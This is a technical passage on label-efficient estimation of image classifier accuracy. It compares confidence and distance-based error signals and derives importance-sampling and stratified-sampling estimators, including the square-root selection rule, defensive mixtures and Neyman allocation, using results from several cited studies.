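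Guerriero and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-100 training and test images may differ too much. Both sets come from the same collection, so overconfidence seems a more likely explanation. Overconfidence might also explain why confidence looks like a weak signal on their CIFAR-10 network, which was 93.6% accurate. Gogulapati measured an AUROC of 0.92 for confidence on a network with similar accuracy (92.9%). If most confidence values are just below 1, their order can still be informative, but a smooth curve fitted to the raw values will hardly show it.

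A signal that ranks errors well may not give a precise accuracy estimate. In *DeepSample*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) compared three signals across 270 combinations of nine image classifiers, five label budgets and six sampling methods that use a signal. They repeated each combination 30 times and counted how often each signal gave the lowest root mean squared error and how often it found the most errors.

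| Signal | Lowest error in the estimate | Most errors found |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 112 | 19 |
| LSA | 85 | 8 |
| Confidence | 73 | 243 |

Selecting inputs by confidence found the most errors in 90% of the configurations but gave the best estimate least often, probably because the raw confidence values were too extreme. When inputs are selected by confidence, an error on a highly confident input gets a very large weight and can distort the estimate. The surprise measures had a weaker effect on which inputs were selected. With one method and 200 labels from MNIST, selecting by confidence found about 70 errors, selecting by each surprise measure found about 25, and random sampling found about 15.

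The margins in the first column are also modest. If the three signals were equally good, each would have won about 90 configurations, and the counts do not measure how large each win was. The counts are a reason to be careful with raw confidence, but they only weakly justify the extra work of computing DSA.

Confidence still ranked errors best in a late-2026 study by Gogulapati, which compared it with the distance from an image's activations to the average activations for its predicted class. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.92, the distance 0.82, and a fitted combination of confidence, distance and entropy 0.88. The study used one training run of one network, and its distance measure was cruder than DSA.

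*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports broader tests, of networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, on 77 sets of corrupted or unusual images. For a vision transformer, confidence had an average AUROC of 0.854. TrustScore, which resembles DSA in comparing distances to the predicted class and to other classes, had 0.826. Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, adds a distance measure to confidence. This measure excludes the directions in which the classes differ most, because confidence already reflects those. CANARY scored 0.855 on the transformer and raised the AUROC on a weaker network from 0.832 to 0.841.

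On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, a score based on distance to the decision boundary beat confidence on a ResNet-18, 0.801 to 0.792, but it did worse than confidence on most of the ImageNet tests. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect a confident error when the image looks typical of the wrong class. Confidence is the signal to try first, and the gains from adding others have so far been small.

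### Check the signal on labelled data

These averages may not apply to a particular network, so it is worth testing the signal on labelled inputs that the network did not train on. Training inputs will not do, because the network has largely learned their answers. The tester sorts the labelled inputs by the signal, cuts the list into bins and compares the error rates. Gogulapati's counts for 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images give this result for confidence and for the simple distance:

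| Bin | Errors, sorted by confidence | Errors, sorted by distance |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-risk 5,000 | 8 (0.2%) | 48 (1.0%) |
| Next 2,000 | 35 (1.8%) | 109 (5.5%) |
| Next 1,000 | 55 (5.5%) | 112 (11.2%) |
| Next 1,000 | 185 (18.5%) | 192 (19.2%) |
| Highest-risk 1,000 | 425 (42.5%) | 247 (24.7%) |

A signal unrelated to errors would give an error rate of about 7% in every bin. Both signals predict errors much better than that, but the last bin contains 60% of the errors when inputs are binned by confidence and only 35% when they are binned by distance. If the error rate is nearly the same in every bin, the tester should look for another signal or stay with simple random sampling.

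The tester can use the same bins to detect poor calibration by comparing the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there. If confidence is consistently higher, the network is overconfident and needs a temperature above 1.

The check works with far fewer labels if the bins are coarser. With 500 labelled images from the same source, we would expect about 21 errors among the 50 least confident and 14 among the other 450. The 95% Wilson intervals for the two error rates would then be 29% to 56% and 1.9% to 5.2%, leaving little doubt that the signal predicts errors. For a network as accurate as the 99.05% MNIST one, we would expect only about five errors in 500 labelled images, too few to estimate any bin's error rate precisely.

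A tester without held-out labels can label a random sample from the pool and use it for the check. Those labels also give an unbiased first estimate of accuracy. If the labelled data come from elsewhere, the tester should compare the signal's distribution in those data with its distribution in the pool, which takes no new labels. For example, if 10% of the supplier's images have a confidence below 0.8 but 30% of the hospital's do, the hospital's images are probably harder or different in kind, and the error rates from the supplier's bins may not apply to them.

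## Sample likely errors more often and reweight

A tester with a good error signal can sample likely errors more often. The sample then contains a larger share of errors than the pool does, so the estimate has to give each of them less weight. This technique, called importance sampling, can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. However, the most obvious way of choosing the selection probabilities gains nothing, and a misleading signal can make the estimate much worse than one from simple random sampling.

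### The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator

The tester gives every input i in the pool a selection probability qᵢ, with all N of them adding up to 1. A computer then makes n independent draws with these probabilities, and the tester labels the inputs it draws. Write R for the pool's error rate, 1 − θ. The estimate is

R̂ = (1/n) Σ eᵢ/(N qᵢ)

with the sum running over the n draws, and the estimated accuracy is 1 − R̂. This is the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, named after two survey statisticians. Guerriero and colleagues use it for one of the methods in *DeepSample*.

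The factor wᵢ = 1/(N qᵢ) is the importance weight. If an input is three times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling, its weight is one third. If every qᵢ is 1/N, all the weights are 1 and the estimate is the unweighted share of errors, k/n.

The proof that R̂ is unbiased takes one line. A single draw picks input i with probability qᵢ and then contributes eᵢ/(N qᵢ), so its average contribution is

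Σ qᵢ × eᵢ/(N qᵢ) = (1/N) Σ eᵢ = R

with the sum now running over the whole pool. The selection probabilities cancel, so the estimate is unbiased even if the signal is useless. The only condition is that every misclassified input has a positive qᵢ. Since the tester does not know which inputs those are, every input needs one. It is easy to break this condition by accident. *DeepSample* rescales the surprise measures so that the lowest value in the pool becomes 0, and then selects in proportion to the result. The least surprising input can therefore never come up, and those just above it have enormous weights.

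The variance of a single draw is the average of its square minus R². Since eᵢ is 0 or 1, eᵢ² = eᵢ, and the average square is

Σ qᵢ × eᵢ/(N qᵢ)² = (1/N) Σ wᵢeᵢ

The n draws are independent, so

Var(R̂) = V/n, where V = (1/N) Σ wᵢeᵢ − R²

The variance per label, V, depends only on the weights of the misclassified inputs, so a good choice of q keeps those weights small. When all weights equal 1, V is R − R² = θ(1−θ), the value for random draws with replacement.

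This scheme can draw the same input twice. Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010) point out in *Active Risk Estimation* that the tester can then reuse the earlier label. Repeats are rare with a few hundred labels and a pool of 10,000. Sampling without replacement needs different weights when the probabilities change from draw to draw. Those weights are covered later, with the methods that use a second model.

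### The best selection probabilities

If the tester knew which inputs the network gets wrong, it would be best to draw only from those, with equal probability. There are NR of them, so each would have q = 1/(NR) and weight R. Every draw would then contribute R, and the variance would be zero. But LLorente and Martino (2025) remark in *Optimality in importance sampling* that scaling these ideal probabilities requires R, the number the tester is trying to estimate.

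What a tester can hope to have is an error probability pᵢ for each input. Call these probabilities right if they match the pool, so that of all the inputs with pᵢ = 0.3, for example, 30% are errors. If q depends on an input only through pᵢ, the sum Σ wᵢeᵢ then equals Σ wᵢpᵢ, and

V = (1/N²) Σ pᵢ/qᵢ − R²

The best q makes Σ pᵢ/qᵢ as small as possible while the qᵢ add up to 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the answer:

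(Σ √pᵢ)² = (Σ √(pᵢ/qᵢ) × √qᵢ)² ≤ (Σ pᵢ/qᵢ) × (Σ qᵢ) = Σ pᵢ/qᵢ

The two sides are equal only when qᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ. An input that is nine times as likely to be misclassified should therefore be three times as likely to be sampled.

With this rule, V is the square of the average √pᵢ, minus R². The average of pᵢ is R, so V can also be written as

V = R(1−R) − Var(√p)

where Var(√p) is the variance of √pᵢ across the pool. The gain over random sampling is exactly this last term. If every input is equally likely to be an error, the term is zero and there is nothing to gain. If the signal is perfect, so that every pᵢ is 0 or 1, the term equals R(1−R) and the estimate has no variance at all.

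The error counts by confidence bin in the previous section can be used to estimate the gain for a real network, Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 classifier. If pᵢ is the error rate of the bin that image i falls in, the variance per label is 0.0658 for random sampling and 0.0267 for the square-root rule, a relative efficiency of about 2.5. The relative efficiency is only about 1.5 when the bins are based on distance instead of confidence. These figures are slightly optimistic because the same labels were used to set the probabilities and to judge the result.

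The square-root rule goes back at least to Sawade and colleagues, who derived a close relative of it for a slightly different estimator. Their formula is

q ∝ √((1−2R)p + R²)

and when errors are rare it is close to √p for all inputs except those with very small p. Since neither R nor p is known, they took both from the network's own confidence.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, reached the rule from another direction. They wanted to estimate the average of some unknown label, such as the share of people who approve of a president, with the help of a model f that predicts each person's answer. In their scheme each label Y is collected with a probability π that depends on the input X, and the best choice is

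π ∝ √E[(Y − f)² | X]

For yes-or-no answers, (Y − f)² is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. The expression under the root is therefore p, the model's probability of error, and the rule is again √p.

### Why sampling in proportion to p gains nothing

It is tempting to leave out the square root and select inputs in proportion to their error probability. Then qᵢ = pᵢ/(NR), because the pᵢ add up to NR. Putting this into the formula for V makes every term of the sum the same:

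V = (1/N²) Σ pᵢ × NR/pᵢ − R² = (1/N²) × N × NR − R² = R − R²

This is exactly the variance of simple random sampling. The result holds for any pool and any error probabilities, however well the signal separates the errors from the rest, as long as the probabilities are correct and none is zero.

The example pool of 9,000 easy inputs (1% errors) and 1,000 hard ones (30% errors) shows how this can happen. The table gives the expected result of 200 draws when the tester knows both error rates.

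| | Random | q ∝ p | q ∝ √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy inputs drawn | 180 | 46 | 124 |
| Hard inputs drawn | 20 | 154 | 76 |
| Errors found | 8 | 47 | 24 |
| Weight of an easy input | 1 | 3.9 | 1.45 |
| Weight of a hard input | 1 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Variance per label | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | 0.0194 |
| Standard error (points) | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0.99 |

Selecting in proportion to p finds six times as many errors as random sampling, but its estimate is no more precise. It labels enough hard inputs to estimate their error rate very precisely. However, only 46 labels go to the 9,000 easy inputs, which contain almost a quarter of the errors, so their error rate is poorly estimated. Nearly all the errors it finds are on hard inputs, which carry little weight. Each one moves the estimated accuracy by only 0.065 of a percentage point, compared with 1.95 points for an error on an easy input. About 63% of samples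 contain no errors on easy inputs, and their estimates centre on 97.0%. One such error lowers the estimate to about 95%, so few samples give an estimate near the true accuracy of 96.1%.

The square-root rule finds about half as many errors, yet it cuts the variance nearly in half. Its relative efficiency is 0.0375/0.0194, or about 1.93, so 200 labels do the work of about 386 random ones. (Random sampling without replacement has a 2% lower variance at this budget, which brings the figure down to 1.89.) An easy error now moves the estimate by 0.72 points and a hard one by 0.13. A tester who finds one easy error and 23 hard ones, for example, calculates

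R̂ = (1 × 1.448 + 23 × 0.264)/200 = 3.8%

and reports an accuracy of 96.2%.

The general rule is to sample in proportion to the square root of the expected squared loss, which for accuracy is the square root of p. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues use this rule and note that it is the better approximation when the true loss is unknown. Several other published methods leave out the root. Kossen and colleagues argue that the best a tester can hope for is to sample in proportion to the expected loss, which for accuracy is p. The calculation above shows that this is wrong for accuracy. The two rules nearly agree when the loss hardly varies for a given input, but a 0-or-1 error varies as much as any quantity with the same average and range can. Guerriero and colleagues also select in proportion to the signal itself, which fits their finding that sampling by confidence turned up the most errors but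 seldom gave the best estimate.

Zrnic and Candès also depart from their own optimal rule. For yes-or-no labels, their practical method samples in proportion to 1 minus the confidence, which is proportional to p if the model is calibrated, and then mixes in some uniform sampling. The mixing has much of the effect that the square root would have had.

In practice the pᵢ are never exactly right, so q ∝ p does better or worse than random sampling, depending on calibration. If the tester believes that the easy inputs have a 3% error rate when the true rate is 1%, the probabilities are less extreme than they should be, and V falls to 0.57 of its value for random sampling. An underconfident network could cause this kind of error. An overconfident network makes the probabilities too extreme instead.

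### When the signal is wrong

Suppose the network is overconfident about the easy inputs, and the tester believes that their error rate is 0.1% when it is really 1%. The belief about the hard inputs is correct. With q ∝ p, each easy input now has a weight of 30.9, and

V = 0.009 × 30.9 + 0.03 × 0.103 − 0.039² = 0.280

Here 0.009 and 0.03 are the easy and hard errors as shares of the pool. This variance is about 7.5 times that of random sampling, so the tester would need about 1,500 labels to match 200 random ones.

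A typical run would not reveal the problem. Only about six of the 200 draws go to easy inputs, and in 94% of samples none of those six is an error. The estimated accuracy is then around 97.0% and varies by only about a third of a point between such samples, so nearly every tester would see a stable and fairly precise-looking result that is almost a point too high. In the other 6% of samples, one easy error usually turns up, which adds 15 points to the estimated error rate and lowers the estimated accuracy to about 82%. The estimator is still unbiased, because the rare estimates near 82% balance the common ones near 97%, but that is little help to someone who will run the test only once.

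The same tenfold error in p does much less harm under the square-root rule, because it becomes only about a threefold error in √p. The weight of an easy input therefore rises to 2.6 instead of 30.9, and V is 0.0267, still only about 0.71 times the variance of random sampling.

Sawade and colleagues found that their rule gave better estimates than random sampling in some experiments and worse ones in another. They tested a spam filter on emails that arrived after its training period, and two classifiers that told handwritten 4s from 9s on images from a different collection than the training images. All three had error rates between 2% and 3%. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates based on their rule were clearly closer to the truth than those from random sampling, and for the spam filter 70 selected emails gave about as accurate an estimate as 200 random ones. They then repeated the test with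 naive Bayes, a simple classifier that is often extremely overconfident because it treats every feature of an input as independent evidence. Random sampling now did better, because their rule, though close to the square root, seldom selected the inputs on which naive Bayes was confidently wrong.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) found the same thing in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, where they estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from a Pew Research Center post-election poll. They deliberately trained the predicting model on a small dataset so that its uncertainty scores would be poor. Over 500 trials, selecting people by these scores gave a smaller effective sample size than selecting them uniformly, and the results varied much more. They attribute this to a few extreme selection probabilities.

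### Mix in some uniform sampling

The remedy is to make a fixed share of the draws uniform. If λ is that share and q is the rule based on the signal, the tester uses

q′ᵢ = (1−λ) qᵢ + λ/N

Each draw can use the uniform rule with probability λ and the signal-based rule otherwise. Its weight must use the combined q′, whichever rule produced it. An exercise in Owen's *Monte Carlo* (2018) is to show that weighting each draw using only the rule that produced it gives a higher variance.

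Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, introduced this idea as a defence against badly chosen probabilities. Since q′ᵢ is at least λ/N, every weight satisfies

w′ᵢ = 1/(N q′ᵢ) ≤ 1/λ

With 20% uniform sampling, no weight can be above 5, however wrong the signal is. The cap also limits the variance. Since (1/N) Σ wᵢeᵢ is at most R/λ, V is at most R/λ − R². For the example pool, this limit is 5.2 times the variance of random sampling with λ = 0.2, and 2.0 times with λ = 0.5. These are worst cases, in which nearly all the errors lie where the signal predicted none.

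The next table shows the variance in the example pool as a multiple of the variance of random sampling. In the last column, the tester believes the easy inputs have a 0.1% error rate.

| Rule | Signal right | Signal wrong |
|---|---|---|
| q ∝ p | 1.00 | 7.46 |
| q ∝ p, 20% uniform | 0.68 | 1.12 |
| q ∝ p, 50% uniform | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| q ∝ √p | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| q ∝ √p, 20% uniform | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| q ∝ √p, 50% uniform | 0.58 | 0.52 |

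When the signal is wrong, mixing in 20% uniform sampling reduces the variance of q ∝ p from about 7.5 times that of random sampling to about 1.1 times. About 41 of the 200 draws go to easy inputs instead of six. For the square-root rule, mixing lowers the variance when the signal is wrong and raises it only slightly when the signal is right.

Mixing in uniform sampling also improves q ∝ p when the signal is right, even though each rule alone has the same variance as random sampling. V contains terms of the form pᵢ/qᵢ, and 1/q is a convex function, so its curve lies below the straight line between any two of its points. The mixture therefore has lower variance than either rule alone whenever the error probabilities differ. In a pool with only two groups, one mixture reproduces the square-root rule exactly. For the example pool, that mixture is 58% uniform sampling.

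Hesterberg generally used a share between 10% and 50%, with more uniform sampling when the other rule was less trustworthy, and found that the results were not very sensitive to the choice. Zrnic and Candès use 50% by default when they have no earlier data. When labelled data are available, they suggest choosing the share that would have given the lowest variance on those data. For accuracy, the tester calculates the weight each misclassified input in the labelled set would have had for several values of λ, and picks the λ with the smallest total weight.

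This works only if the labelled set contains enough errors. With only a handful, as for the MNIST network, a single confident mistake could decide the outcome. Li, Zrnic and Candès address this by fitting a model of the error rate, assuming the fitted values may be wrong by up to a set amount, and choosing the mixture that does best in the worst case. The more error in the fitted values the tester allows for, the closer the mixture gets to uniform sampling. They prove that if the tester can estimate the best mixture consistently, then in large samples the resulting estimate is at least as precise as with either rule alone. In their test on the approval poll, where selecting by the scores alone had done worse than uniform sampling, the tuned mixture beat both.

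The theorem does not guarantee that a few dozen labels are enough to find the best mixture. For a budget of a few hundred labels, the square-root rule with 20% to 50% uniform sampling seems sensible, since it cut the variance by at least 40% in both columns of the table.

### Self-normalised weights

The importance weights average to 1 over repeated draws, but in any one sample they usually average a little more or less. Some methods correct for this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

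R̂ₛ = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This is the self-normalised estimator, which Sawade and colleagues used. The tester needs to know the selection probabilities only up to a common factor, because the factor cancels. As Llorente and Martino point out, the estimate always lies between the smallest and largest values observed, so an estimated error rate can never exceed 100%. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimate has no such limit. With the wrong signal and q ∝ p from the example above, and only 20 labels, a single easy error would put it above 150%.

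Dividing by a random quantity introduces a small bias. Sawade and colleagues note that the squared bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n², faster than the variance, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For the example pool with the square-root rule and 200 labels, the self-normalised estimate of the error rate is too high by about 0.015 percentage points on average, with a standard error of about one percentage point.

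The variance is the more important difference. The error of the estimate is

R̂ₛ − R = Σ wᵢ(eᵢ − R) / Σ wᵢ

and for large n the denominator is close to n. The variance per label is therefore approximately

Vₛ = (1/N) Σ wᵢ(eᵢ − R)²

Here the correctly classified inputs count too, because each contributes R² times its weight. This also leads to the formula of Sawade and colleagues. If an input is misclassified with probability p, the average of (e − R)² is p(1−R)² + (1−p)R², which simplifies to (1−2R)p + R². The best q is proportional to the square root of this average.

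For the example pool, even the best q gives Vₛ = 0.0213, about 10% more than the 0.0194 of the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that self-normalising lowers the variance exactly when the average weight of the misclassified inputs is greater than the midpoint between 1 and the average weight of the whole pool. When the sampling succeeds in favouring errors, the misclassified inputs have an average weight below 1, while the average over the whole pool is never below 1. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator then has the lower variance in large samples.

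The self-normalised version does better than the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator when the signal is unrelated to the errors, especially if errors are common. Suppose a useless signal gives the pool an average weight of 2 for the CIFAR-100 network, which has a 29.5% error rate. The variance per label is then 0.50 for the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator and 0.42 for the self-normalised one, which is still about twice the 0.21 that simple random sampling would have given.

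Hesterberg measured the difference in a small simulation. He used 40 draws concentrated around a threshold to estimate the probability that a bell-shaped random quantity exceeds it. The true probability was 1%. The mean squared error of the unnormalised estimate was about 36 times lower than with simple random sampling, while that of the self-normalised estimate was 1.7 times higher. When 10% of the draws came from the original distribution, the self-normalised estimate's error fell to about 10 times lower than with simple random sampling, and the unnormalised estimate's error hardly changed. He recommended the unnormalised estimate for small probabilities.

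He also estimated the complementary probability of 99% from the same draws, and the error of the unnormalised estimate was thousands of times larger than that of simple random sampling. A tester can make the same mistake by weighting the correct answers instead of the errors. The average of (1 − eᵢ)/(N qᵢ) is an unbiased estimate of accuracy, but in the example pool with the square-root rule its variance per label is 0.385, about 20 times that of 1 − R̂. Nearly every draw is a correct answer, so the estimate depends mostly on the sum of the weights, which varies from sample to sample. The self-normalised estimator gives the same accuracy estimate whether the tester weights the correct answers or the errors.

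Hesterberg's regression estimator makes better use of the weights' known average of 1. It measures how the weighted errors vary with the weights in the sample and corrects the estimate for the difference between the sample's average weight and 1. In large samples its variance is never higher than that of the other two estimators. For the example pool the gain is small, from 0.0194 to about 0.0185. Hesterberg warns that the regression estimate can be worse than the plain one in small samples if no uniform sampling is mixed in.

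There is also a limit to what self-normalised weights can achieve with even a perfect signal. Owen notes that the ideal selection for a rare event draws it only half the time, and that the variance cannot approach zero. For accuracy, the lowest possible variance per label is (2R(1−R))², which makes the highest possible relative efficiency

1 / (4R(1−R))

For the MNIST network, which has an error rate of 0.95%, this is about 27 and hardly matters. For the CIFAR-100 network it is only 1.2, so a tester using self-normalised weights could save at most about 17% of the labels, even if they knew in advance which inputs the network gets wrong.

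## Divide the pool into strata

Importance sampling favours the hard inputs in the example pool, but it leaves their exact number in the sample to chance. In stratified sampling, a tester can fix that number in advance by dividing the pool into groups, called strata, and deciding how many inputs to label from each. Stratified sampling can use the same error signals as importance sampling, and a misleading signal usually does less harm.

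### Group, sample and combine

The tester sorts the pool by an error signal and cuts the list into strata. Stratum h contains Nₕ inputs, which is a share Wₕ = Nₕ/N of the pool. From each stratum the tester draws nₕ inputs by simple random sampling and labels them. If the network errs on kₕ of them, the estimated error rate of the pool is

R̂ = Σ Wₕ kₕ/nₕ

with the sum running over the strata. Each kₕ/nₕ is an unbiased estimate of the error rate Rₕ in its stratum, and the tester knows every Wₕ exactly. R̂ is therefore unbiased, provided that every stratum gets at least one label and the tester fixes the numbers nₕ beforehand.

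Suppose a tester labels 132 easy and 68 hard inputs from the example pool and finds 1 error among the easy ones and 20 among the hard ones. Then

R̂ = 0.9 × 1/132 + 0.1 × 20/68 = 3.6%

and the estimated accuracy is 96.4%, close to the true 96.1%. Without the weights, 21 errors in 200 labels would have given 89.5%.

The draws in different strata are independent, so their variances add up. Ignoring the finite population correction,

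Var(R̂) = Σ Wₕ² Sₕ²/nₕ, where Sₕ² = Rₕ(1−Rₕ)

Sₕ is the standard deviation of the 0-or-1 errors in stratum h. It is small where the network is nearly always right and largest where the network is wrong half the time.

### Proportional allocation

The simplest plan gives each stratum the same share of the labels as it has of the pool, so nₕ = nWₕ. The estimate is then just the share of errors in the whole sample, and the variance per label is Σ WₕRₕ(1−Rₕ). To compare this with random sampling, split the variance of random sampling into two parts:

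R(1−R) = Σ WₕRₕ(1−Rₕ) + Σ Wₕ(Rₕ−R)²

Multiplying out the right-hand side and using Σ WₕRₕ = R confirms the equation. The last term measures how much the error rate differs between strata. Proportional allocation removes this term from the variance, and since a sum of squares cannot be negative, the variance cannot be higher than under simple random sampling. If the signal is useless and all strata have the same error rate, the two methods have the same variance.

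For the example pool, the variance of 0.0375 splits into 0.0299 within strata and 0.0076 between strata. Proportional allocation therefore has a variance per label of 0.0299 and a relative efficiency of 1.25. With this allocation, a sample of 200 always contains 180 easy and 20 hard inputs.

Two small effects keep the guarantee from being exact. The finite-pool formulas contain a factor Nₕ/(Nₕ−1) for each stratum, but with ten strata of 1,000 inputs each, unrelated to errors, this raises the variance by less than 0.1%. Rounding nWₕ to a whole number can matter more. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) divided MNIST by predicted digit, which has little to do with errors. With 100 labels, the relative efficiency was 0.95, with a standard error of 0.07. The shortfall below 1 could be chance, but the paper's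 algorithm also rounds each stratum's share down, which would leave about five of the 100 labels unused.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested stratification on language models' answers that people had rated and an automatic judge had scored. In eight comparisons on people's preferences between answers, ten strata based on the scores had relative efficiencies between 1.07 and 1.62. When they shuffled the scores at random among the answers, the error was about the same as without score strata, which shows that the gain came from the information in the scores.

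### Neyman allocation

Proportional allocation spends 180 of 200 labels on easy inputs, where nearly every answer is the same. The best split minimises Σ Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ for a fixed total n. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(Σ WₕSₕ)² ≤ (Σ Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ) × (Σ nₕ)

The two sides are equal only when nₕ is proportional to WₕSₕ, so the tester should divide the labels among the strata in proportion to each stratum's size times its standard deviation. This is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, and its variance per label is (Σ WₕSₕ)².

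In the example pool, S is 0.0995 for the easy inputs and 0.458 for the hard ones, so the variance per label is (0.9 × 0.0995 + 0.1 × 0.458)² = 0.0183.

| 200 labels | Random | Proportional | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy inputs labelled | about 180 | 180 | 132 |
| Hard inputs labelled | about 20 | 20 | 68 |
| Expected errors found | 8 | 8 | 22 |
| Variance per label | 0.0375 | 0.0299 | 0.0183 |
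| Standard error (points) | 1.37 | 1.22 | 0.96 |
| Relative efficiency | 1 | 1.25 | 2.05 |

When errors are rare, Sₕ is close to √Rₕ, so Neyman allocation is nearly the square-root rule of importance sampling applied to whole strata. Its variance is slightly lower (0.0183 against 0.0194) because the number of hard inputs in the sample is fixed. Neyman allocation would also be slightly more efficient for Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 network. With his five confidence bins as strata, its relative efficiency would be about 2.7, compared with about 2.5 for the square-root rule and about 1.3 for proportional allocation.

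For very accurate networks, nearly all the possible gain comes from how the labels are allocated among the strata. If a signal placed all 95 errors of the 99.05% accurate MNIST network among the 500 riskiest inputs, the error rate there would be 19%. Proportional allocation would lower the variance by only 18%, because just ten of 200 labels would go to those inputs. Neyman allocation would give them all 200 labels, but the tester would then not discover any errors the signal had missed among the other 9,500 inputs.

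### When the signal is wrong

Importance sampling can give one extremely confident error an enormous weight. Stratified sampling gives that input the same weight as every other labelled input in its stratum, because the signal only decides which stratum each input belongs to. If the tester sorts the inputs by confidence and cuts the list at fixed positions, an overconfident network produces the same strata as a calibrated one that ranks the inputs in the same order.

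Bad calibration can still distort Neyman allocation if the tester calculates the standard deviations from confidence. In the earlier case, the tester believes the easy inputs have a 0.1% error rate when the true rate is 1%. Using Neyman allocation, the tester then labels 77 easy and 123 hard inputs, and the variance is 0.65 times that of random sampling. With the same mistake, the variance was 0.71 times that of random sampling for the square-root rule and 7.5 times for selection in proportion to p.

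A more extreme belief, such as a rate of 0.001%, would assign only about 12 labels to the easy inputs and raise the variance to 3.7 times that of random sampling. Setting a minimum number of labels for each stratum prevents this. If every stratum gets at least half its proportional share, each term Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ is at most twice its value under proportional allocation, and so is the total. For the example pool with 200 labels, the worst split this minimum allows is 190 easy and 10 hard inputs, which has about 1.35 times the variance of random sampling.

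### Confidence strata and cross-entropy sampling in 2019

Li and colleagues ran an early test of confidence strata on neural networks. They put the 80% of inputs with the highest confidence in one stratum, the next 10% in another and the lowest 10% in a third. After some pilot experiments, they gave these strata 20%, 40% and 40% of the labels. They then estimated the accuracy of small MNIST networks from 35 to 180 labels, with 50 repetitions at each sample size.

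For three normally trained networks, with accuracies from 93.1% to 98.7%, the relative efficiency was between 2.6 and 5.1. Three other networks were trained on data in which two digits, such as 8 and 0, had swapped labels, and were tested on the correct labels. Their accuracy was below 80%, and the relative efficiency fell to between 0.26 and 0.34, so the mean squared error was three to four times that of random sampling.

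They concluded that confidence strata are not robust. The allocation explains most of the failure, however. A network that has learned to call every 8 a 0 does so confidently, so its confidence says little about its errors. If all three strata have the same error rate, the variance relative to random sampling is

0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25

which is close to the ratios they measured, 2.9 to 3.8. With proportional allocation, the same strata would have done no worse than random sampling.

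Li and colleagues preferred a method of their own, cross-entropy sampling, which looks for a sample whose activations in the network's last hidden layer resemble the pool's. It divides the output range of each neuron into 20 sections. For one neuron, let P(z) be the share of the pool in section z and Q(z) the share of the sample. The cross-entropy is

−Σ P(z) log Q(z)

and it is lowest when the two sets of shares are equal. The algorithm starts with 30 random inputs. At each step it draws 300 random groups of five, adds the group that gives the lowest cross-entropy averaged over all neurons, and continues until the sample is full. The estimate is the plain share of correct predictions.

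In 20 experiments, the relative efficiency was between about 1.4 and 2.7. It was 1.4 to 1.7 for the normal MNIST networks and 2.0 to 2.6 for those trained on swapped labels. Confidence strata did better on the normal MNIST networks. For two large networks on ImageNet, with normal and low-resolution images, the relative efficiency was 1.8 to 2.3. The other experiments, which used networks that steer a car and very small pools, gave similar results. Choosing 100 inputs took 8 seconds for an MNIST network and 7 minutes for a large ImageNet one.

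Li and colleagues state that the estimate is unbiased. Their argument would hold if the method drew inputs at random from among those with the same activations, and drew each kind as often as it occurs in the pool. But the search matches each neuron separately, and it makes some inputs more likely than others to enter the sample. Nobody has calculated how much more likely, so no weights can correct for the difference. The search also favours groups containing unusual inputs, because cross-entropy is infinite when a section that occurs in the pool is missing from the sample. A kind of input that makes up 0.1% of the pool makes up 1% of a sample of 100 if it appears once. If the network errs more on unusual inputs, the estimated accuracy may therefore tend to be too low.

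The measured gains include the effect of any bias, because Li and colleagues compared the estimates with the true accuracy. They report that the advantage over random sampling stayed stable up to 2,500 labels. A substantial fixed bias would have reduced this advantage as labels were added, so the bias was probably small in that experiment. It may not be small for another network.

### Strata based on predicted accuracy

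How should a tester draw the boundaries? Let pᵢ be the true probability that the network errs on input i. The expected variance per label under proportional allocation is then approximately

(1/N) Σ pᵢ(1−pᵢ) + the variance of p within strata

Only the last term depends on the boundaries, so Fogliato and colleagues recommend k-means clustering on the predicted probability that the network is correct. K-means is a standard algorithm that looks for the k groups with the smallest total squared distance between members and their group's average. Clustering the images by their content has no further advantage if this prediction is good.

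Fogliato and colleagues tested the idea on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text, used here without training on the task's own images. Their 34 tasks ranged from digits and cars to satellite pictures and eye scans. They formed ten strata in each task using either numerical descriptions of the images, CLIP's own confidence, or the probability that a larger CLIP model gave to the class the tested model had chosen. In one version they also calibrated that probability on labelled data. The next table gives their results for three of the tasks, converted to relative efficiency.

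| Strata and allocation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions, proportional | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Own confidence, proportional | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Own confidence, Neyman | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Larger model, proportional | 2.4 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| Larger model, Neyman | 2.9 | 1.9 | 9.1 |
| Larger model calibrated, proportional | 2.6 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Larger model calibrated, Neyman | 5.0 | 2.7 | 8.3 |

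A better predictor of errors helped more than a better allocation. Calibration hardly changed the results for proportional allocation, as expected, but it greatly improved Neyman allocation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The paper's abstract reports a tenfold gain, and its introduction reports that gain on CIFAR-10. But the detailed results show a fivefold gain on CIFAR-10, and the largest gain is about ninefold, on MNIST.

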